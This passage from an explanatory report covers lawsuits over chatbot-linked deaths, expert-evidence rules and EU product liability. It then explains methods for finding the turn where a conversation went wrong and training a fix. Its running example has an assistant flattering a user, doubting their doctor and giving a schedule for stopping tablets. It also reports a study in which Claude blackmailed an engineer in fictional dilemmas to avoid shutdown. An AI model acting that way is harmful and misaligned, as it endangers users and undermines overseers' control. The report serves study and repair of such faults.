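Brooks and the other plaintiffs who asked for the cases to be grouped blame features that affect every conversation. Their petition lists stored memories of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability, among others. According to Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, the mother of Austin Gordon, who died in 2025, makes a similar argument in a lawsuit that documents years of his chats over 59 pages. For claims like these, replaying a conversation with the memory feature switched off would be more useful than replacing any one turn.

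An earlier case ended without a decision on causation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged it. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no jury heard the evidence.

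In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits, which are separate but share large identical passages. Suits about a company's general practices may not need to prove what one conversation did to one person, so they will probably rely less on this kind of analysis.

Claimants who want to replay a conversation will need access to the original model. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant material from the other through a process called discovery. The federal and California rules let a party "test or sample" electronic records as well as copy them, and a claimant could argue that this covers supervised replays on the model. The company would probably object to the cost and the risk to its trade secrets, and no known ruling settles the question.

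### Whether a court would admit the evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert evidence in a US federal court has to show that, more likely than not, the evidence will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several questions for judging a method, including whether anyone can test it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and whether experts in the field accept it.

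Replay does well on testability because the other side, if it has the same model, can repeat the replays, vary the replacement text and check the placebo rate.

The method's error rate is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how often it picks the wrong turn in harmful conversations with real users. The nearest evidence comes from coding agents, where Shen and colleagues' search usually missed the step with the largest drop in simulated repeats. An expert can more easily defend an estimate of how much one chosen reply changed the rate of schedules, because statisticians know how to calculate the sampling error of a rate.

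General acceptance would also be hard to show. Most of these methods date from 2025 or 2026, and there is no agreed procedure for choosing replacement text or simulating a user. The model's own account of its failure would surely do worst. When Subramanian and colleagues tested failed models, the models' explanations nearly always attributed the failure to a user turn, whether or not any evidence implicated one.

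Evidence must also fit the question in dispute. A replay that replaces reply 5 may be scientifically sound but provide little evidence about whether the company should have added a safeguard. An attribution method that can flag only user turns fits even worse, because it can't test whether the assistant was at fault. Judges may also exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, which is a risk for an expert who uses simulated users to infer what this user would have done.

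These federal rules don't govern the coordinated ChatGPT cases, which are in California's state courts. Judges there exclude speculative expert opinions and admit a new scientific technique only if scientists in the relevant field generally accept it. Replay might therefore have to meet a stricter test in the cases where it would be most useful.

Claimants may not need this analysis to prove liability. In September 2025, a California judge allowed 10 of 11 experts to testify that social media had generally caused mental health problems in young people. Their opinions focused on the platforms' features and not just on content, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). This is evidence of *general causation* (a product can cause a kind of harm) rather than *specific causation* (it harmed a particular person). Juries or judges in California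 and New Mexico found social media companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 is written for expert witnesses, so a lawyer might try to avoid it by presenting a program's output without one. For example, the lawyer could hand the jury an MTAG-Probe chart that highlights the user's messages, and call only the technician who ran the program. Proposed federal Rule 707 would close this gap. As first published in August 2025, it would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

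The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence isn't in force. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and some thought the rule premature. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend action and produced a new draft limited to artificial intelligence. Under this draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to get reasonable notice.

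The committee planned a conference with technical experts for October 2026, according to LexVisio (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that, as of May, any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

The delay matters little for a properly presented replay because, as Furman points out, Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert relies on AI. The proposed rule would probably not affect the original transcript either. A lawyer offers reply 5 to prove what the assistant told the user, not as an expert opinion that the doctor made a mistake.

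### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Claimants in the European Union may soon need less proof under Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to govern earlier products, but these can fall under the new rules if a company later changes them substantially, for example through a software update.

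The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. They have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

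Courts have not yet decided whether bad advice can make a chatbot defective. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper did not become defective by printing wrong health advice, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A company could make the same argument about reply 10. The user would answer that the defect is in the system that gives dangerous advice to a particular person, not in the information itself.

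Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence from the claimant, which might include medical records or other chats. According to the preamble, disclosure can require a company to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it already has. That could include a table of model versions and classifier scores for each reply, but it is less clear whether it would include new replays.

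The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court presumes some of these in certain circumstances.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage |
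| The defect caused the damage | The claimant has established the defect, and the damage is typical of it |
| Either or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely |

In the medicine conversation, suppose the court finds that the assistant's readiness to support stopping prescribed tablets was a defect. A stroke is typical of the damage this defect could cause, so the court would presume that the defect caused it. The user would not have to identify a decisive turn.

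The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and replays may be more useful to it than to the user. It could remove the defect, rerun the conversation and show that the schedule appeared just as often. It could also produce evidence that the user had already decided to stop the tablets. The court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive for claims based on fault that would have let courts presume that a company's fault led to the AI's output. Replays can test that link. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, so how a claimant proves the link still depends on national law.

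### Should courts rely on these analyses?

The best argument for replays is that the usual alternative is worse. Without replays, each side quotes the passages that suit it from a transcript of thousands of messages, and the jury reads those passages already knowing the outcome. A placebo rate at least shows whether the harmful reply was typical of the assistant or a rare accident. Replays can also help an innocent company by showing that a safer design would have made no difference. Companies can run replays privately even if courts exclude them, which could leave only the claimants without the results.

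An exact percentage from replaying the conversation can seem more conclusive than it is. The expert chooses the replacement text, the simulated user, the judge model and the threshold for harm, so each side could hire an expert whose choices produce the result it wants. The replay also needs the original model, which the company controls and may no longer have. Even a flawless replay shows only what the assistant would have said, while the most disputed question may be whether its words changed what a distressed or ill person did.

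These objections are strong enough that no court should accept a replay as proof that one turn caused a death. They are weaker against an expert who testifies only to how often the original model gives the harmful reply with and without a specified safeguard. Federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706 to run that comparison on the preserved model. Both sides should agree on the safeguard, the number of replays and the definition of a harmful reply before anyone sees a result.

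## Turning a located fault into a training fix

Once an investigation has traced the schedule to reply 5, the developer can train the model to answer differently at that point. The replays have already produced much of the training material, but they don't show whether the change will carry over to other users, medicines or kinds of advice.

### Building a preference pair

The developer keeps the prefix, which here runs from the start of the conversation through message 5, where the user asks whether the doctor has made a mistake. The recorded reply 5 becomes the rejected reply, and a better answer to the same message becomes the preferred one. For example, the assistant could say that nobody can judge a diagnosis from a chat and that the user should take these doubts to the doctor or ask for a second opinion. The prefix and the two replies together form a *preference pair*.

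A method from 2023 called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs like this. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | h) / π₀(y⁺ | h) ) − log( π(y⁻ | h) / π₀(y⁻ | h) ) ] )

Here h is the prefix, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1.

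Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the cautious reply 7.4 times as likely as before and cuts the probability of the recorded reply 5 to a twentieth. The logarithms are then about 2 and −3, which differ by 5. Multiplying by β gives 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it would also be 0.47 if the cautious reply had become less likely (a logarithm of −1) and the recorded one much less likely (−6). The model might then usually write a third reply that nobody has checked. The developer should therefore generate new replies to message 5 after training and read them.

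The better reply can come from a person, a stronger model or the model itself. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared the last two while training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to pursue goals in role-played negotiations and other social situations. GPT-4-turbo produced better conversations, but the small model scored 8.11 out of 10 on achieving its goal after training on them, compared with 8.42 after training on its own best attempts. This may be because the small model gave GPT-4-turbo's replies a very low probability. Macar and colleagues' handwritten replacements had a similar weakness in replays.

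The developer could therefore have the model write reply 5 many times, continue the conversation from each version with a simulated user, and keep the version that leads to the fewest schedules. If the model never writes a cautious version, the developer will have to supply one from elsewhere.

### Pivotal token search

Microsoft's phi-4, a small model from December 2024, is a precedent for training at the exact point where an outcome changes. In its case, the points were single tokens in answers to maths, science and programming questions. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes the procedure, called *pivotal token search*.

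The search starts with a complete answer and estimates the chance of success before and after it, by generating many completions from each point and checking them against the correct answer. It then splits the answer in two, repeats the estimates for each part, and keeps splitting each part until the chance of success changes by less than a set amount across it or only one token is left. A token that sharply changes the chance is *pivotal*. The text before it becomes the prefix of a preference pair, where the preferred continuation is a token that raises the chance and the rejected one is a token that lowers it. The search used only questions that the model answered correctly 20 to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.

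Ordinary DPO can reward a token that makes a solution less likely to succeed. In one maths solution, the chance of success began at 31%, rose when the model wrote the word "negative", then fell at a later token. Using the whole solution as a preferred answer would have rewarded both tokens, and the harmful one strongly, because the model had given it a probability of only 0.12.

The search is a form of bisection, so it can miss a token if a later one reverses its effect. The pivotal tokens also often weren't mistakes. In one example, two ways of clearing the fractions from an equation were equally valid, but the model finished more reliably with one of them. Discouraging a valid step does little harm in algebra, but in the medicine conversation it might train the assistant to stop mentioning that the tablets can cause tiredness, if that true statement made a schedule more likely.

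Training on about 250,000 examples, nearly all of them pivotal-token pairs, raised phi-4's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3 to 53.6. Its score on competition maths rose from 77.1 to 80.5, but its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 66.2 to 63.0. Training only on ordinary pairs of full-length answers raised the science score to 52.4 and the maths score to 77.6. It also lowered the instruction-following score to 63.0, so the loss wasn't specific to pivotal-token pairs.

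### Which replies to train

A conversation offers several places to apply the correction.

| Training applies to | What the model learns | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 10 alone | To refuse the schedule after everything that led to it | To avoid turning the user against the doctor |
| Reply 5 alone | To answer the question about the doctor carefully | How to continue if the user keeps pressing |
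| Replies 5 to 7 | To give a careful answer and stay consistent with it | Which of the three replies mattered most |
| Reply 7, with the bad reply 5 left in the prefix | To notice and correct its own earlier mistake | To avoid making the mistake |

Training only on the final reply is the easiest choice, because the investigator doesn't have to locate the fault. It could also protect against schedules that arise in ways the investigator never saw. By message 10, though, the user has skipped tablets and cancelled an appointment, and a refusal may come too late to change their mind.

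The last row, recovery training, seems worth trying because models often perform worse when their own errors stay in the context, and training only on error-free prefixes gives them no practice at correcting mistakes. In the preferred reply 7, the assistant could withdraw its claim about the doctor, explain that stopping the tablets suddenly may cause a pounding heart, and tell the user to get medical help. The developer should also train reply 5, because a later correction may not undo the original claim's effect on the user.

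Ma and colleagues tested the third option, a *segment* of several turns. They started with role-played conversations in which the small model scored below 7 out of 10 on its goal, and used GPT-4o to pick the turn where the model had gone wrong. They then generated five new conversations from the point just before that turn and kept the best one if it beat the original. GPT-4o then chose the part of the better conversation that had made the difference, usually three turns long, and the researchers paired it with an equally long part of the original.

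The loss adds up the single-turn terms over the segment:

L = −log σ( β Σₜ [ log( π(yₜ⁺ | hₜ⁺) / π₀(yₜ⁺ | hₜ⁺) ) − log( π(yₜ⁻ | hₜ⁻) / π₀(yₜ⁻ | hₜ⁻) ) ] )

The sum starts at the faulty turn, where the prefixes hₜ⁺ and hₜ⁻ are the same. They differ afterwards because the other speaker responds to what the model said. The preferred and rejected segments must be the same length for a term in the derivation to cancel. When Ma and colleagues paired a three-turn rejected segment with a one-turn preferred one, the trained model could no longer hold a conversation.

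| Training | Goal score, talking to a copy of itself | Goal score, talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| First differing turn only | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Segment | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| Everything after the faulty turn | 8.19 | 7.97 |
| Whole conversations, started afresh | 8.29 | 8.02 |

Training on segments gave the best results and training on single turns gave the smallest gain, which suggests training on both a better reply 5 and the replies that follow it. The evidence is limited because GPT-4o chose the faulty turns and the segments and also scored the results, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. Three of the researchers checked 40 of the turns GPT-4o had chosen as faulty and on average judged 27 of the choices correct, 11 ambiguous and 2 wrong. Segments can also include turns without errors, as Ma and colleagues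 acknowledge. For example, training on replies 5 to 7 would also discourage reply 6, about diet, which had nothing wrong with it.

### Dividing the reward among turns

DPO trains the model on fixed pairs. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes whole conversations, a program or judge model scores them, and training makes the choices behind the high scores more likely. If the only score comes at the end, it applies to every reply. A low score would then discourage the sound advice in replies 1 and 2 as much as the schedule in reply 10.

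Comparing several versions of every reply would solve this, but *MICA* (2026), which presents a method for training emotional-support assistants, explains that it would take far too much computation. Each version leads to a different conversation, which branches again at the next reply, so five versions of each reply over ten exchanges produce 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible paths. MICA instead combines an immediate score for each reply with a measure of how the rest of that conversation went.

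Another solution is a *critic*, a model that predicts from the conversation so far how well it will end. In its simplest form, the credit for a reply is the change in that prediction:

Aₜ = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁)

V(hₜ) is the predicted final score after turn t. This is the resampling formula with a prediction in place of a measured rate and success in place of harm. It needs no extra continuations, but the critic's errors can build up over a long conversation. *VETTA* (October 2026) trains one critic to value both whole replies and the tokens within each reply. The critic keeps only the early layers of the original model, so it takes less compute to run. The combination improved performance on multi-turn agent tasks.

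The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes methods in which a judge model scores each turn, and others in which a critic has information that the acting model lacks. If that information includes how the conversation ended, the critic could penalise a reply that was reasonable at the time, as an annotator with hindsight might.

*EIBench* (2026) takes its turn-level rewards from a simulated user, whose emotions and relationship with the assistant change after every reply. That is convenient for teaching a model to calm someone down, but it could backfire in the medicine conversation. The user probably felt better when reply 3 took their side and reply 5 confirmed their suspicion, so both replies might have earned high rewards. A developer would need a separate measure of whether the advice was safe.

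### The smallest repair that works

If the preferred reply is longer, warmer and more cautious than the rejected one, the model might mainly learn to write longer replies. It should be more likely to learn the intended correction from pairs that differ only in the faulty part. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) describes a way to produce such pairs from failed agent runs.

For each step in a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow substitutes each one, works out what would happen afterwards, and checks whether the task now succeeds. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction succeeds. CausalFlow keeps the successful correction closest to the original, measured mainly by the share of words that match position by position. Changing "your doctor has probably made a mistake" to "your doctor has possibly made a mistake" keeps six of the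 seven words and scores 0.86. Putting "perhaps" in front of the original sentence would score 0 because it shifts every word by one position, so a measure that allows for insertions seems safer.

CausalFlow found working repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

| Task | Failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 330 | 52.4% |
| Programming | 488 | 41.2% |
| Hard questions needing web search | 146 | 21.9% |
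| Medical questions needing web search | 335 | 44.5% |

The main experiments cost about $85, or around 15 cents per repair. But only the programming repairs had to pass a real test; for the other tasks, a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. People checked 30 repairs from each of the two search tasks and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could assess.

The model that proposed the corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. When the answer was withheld, the share of proposals that worked fell from 63% to 41% on the hard search questions but rose by 6 points on programming. CausalFlow's score also lacks a placebo, so a lucky second attempt could make a harmless step look responsible for the failure.

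Bonagiri and colleagues suggest using the pairs for preference training but leave that to future work. A developer should first confirm each repair with edited and placebo replays, because if the method has picked the wrong turn, training will discourage a harmless reply.

### Adding multi-turn data

A developer can also train for long conversations without locating any fault. Graf and colleagues, whose test compares a model's answer late in a conversation with its answer to the same request alone, created training data for this. They had GPT-4.1 write related or reworded requests to go before ordinary single requests. The original request stayed at the end, so any existing pair of good and bad answers to it remained usable.

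Researchers added these conversations to the training data of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. A score of 50 on their test means a model answers equally well in both settings.

| Training | Multi-turn score | Following instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers, original data | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Imitating good answers, 10,000 conversations added | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
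| Preference pairs, single-turn only | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference pairs, 10,000 conversations added | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| Preference pairs, 20,000 conversations added | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

The largest preference set, which included some conversations where a language model played the user, closed about 60% of the gap to 50. Imitation lowered the other two scores by about five points each, while preference training left them almost unchanged. Graf and colleagues therefore recommend either preference training or using a strong model to write the answers.

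This data probably wouldn't fix the medicine conversation. GPT-4.1 wrote the added requests independently of one another, so the user never grows more distrustful in response to what the assistant has just said. The researchers also built the test conversations much like the training ones, so the gain with real users could be smaller.

### Whether a precise fix generalises

A pair at reply 5 shows the model one good answer to one question. The developer hopes the model will learn not to side with users against experts it hasn't heard from, but it might learn only to be careful about blood pressure tablets.

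The best evidence on training fixes comes from a different kind of fault. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. However, training on these test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

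The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Only 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the dilemmas as the largest set of test-like cases, which had 85 million, and better on an audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's published principles.

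For the medicine conversation, this suggests adding varied examples in which the assistant explains what it can't know from one side of a story. They could involve a tenant and a landlord, or a patient and a therapist. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for some narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting past safeguards, but reply 5 looks more like a symptom of a general tendency to agree. Their work did not start from located turns, so it supports this advice only indirectly.

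Different models can even learn different things from the same pair. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. One model might learn from reply 5 to admit uncertainty, while another might learn to defer to doctors regardless of the evidence.

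Broad training isn't dependable either. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. One open model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved in subjects outside its training and on other alignment tests, but the results on other models were much weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers should therefore assume that a fix is narrow until tests show that it generalises.

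### Testing the fix

The first test replays the conversation from the original prefix on the model before and after training. In the resampling example, only 15% of continuations from message 5 ended in a schedule, because the original model usually wrote a safer reply 5 than the recorded one. Detecting a fall from 15% to 5% takes about 140 continuations from each model. A second replay should keep the bad reply 5 in the context to test whether the new model can recover from it.

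The developer should next reword the prefix without changing its meaning, and then try conversations on other subjects. These held-out conversations should come from different users, since two pairs from one conversation share most of their text. They must also stay out of later training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases that resemble a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

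Excessive refusal needs its own test, using harmless conversations that resemble the harmful one. A user might ask what to say when seeking a second opinion, or want help understanding a tapering schedule their doctor wrote. Some cases should require the assistant to question the doctor's decision, such as a prescription for two drugs that are dangerous together. Detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 3% to 6% takes about 750 such conversations for each model.

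With invented figures, the results might look like this.

| Test | What the developer counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prefix, up to message 5 | Schedules | 15% | 3% |
| Reworded prefix | Schedules | 16% | 6% |
| Prefix including the bad reply 5 | Schedules | 55% | 50% |
| Users who doubt a lawyer or accountant | Risky advice | 14% | 13% |
| Harmless medical questions | Refusals | 2% | 9% |

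The full set of tests shows that the model has learned about only one medicine, hardly recovers from its own mistake, and refuses many more reasonable questions. A developer who ran only the first test would call the fix a success. The developer should also repeat general ability tests, given the losses in instruction-following described above.

### Fixes that don't change the model

A company may want to act before training and testing are finished. It could add a standing instruction telling the model never to give a schedule for stopping prescribed medicine without a doctor. It could also insert reminders during long conversations, which reduced drift somewhat in Dongre and colleagues' experiments. These changes are quick to make and easy to reverse, but the model may not follow an instruction reliably after hundreds of turns.

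CausalFlow can also repair a run while an agent is working. On the medical search questions, this raised accuracy from 30.8% to 61.6%, but the repairs used the correct answer, which nobody has during a live chat. Loci's selective repair removes or checks doubtful assumptions without that answer, but it works only when the user's possible aims can be listed.

Starting a fresh context removes the assistant's earlier claims. This worked for Allan Brooks, who got a sceptical answer when he described his discovery to Gemini in a new chat. But starting fresh can also remove facts the assistant needs. After message 7 of the medicine conversation, a new context should still include the skipped tablets and the pounding heart, but not the claim that the doctor was probably wrong. An automatic summary could easily present that claim as fact, so the company should build the new context from the user's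 own reports and check that they don't just repeat what the assistant told them.
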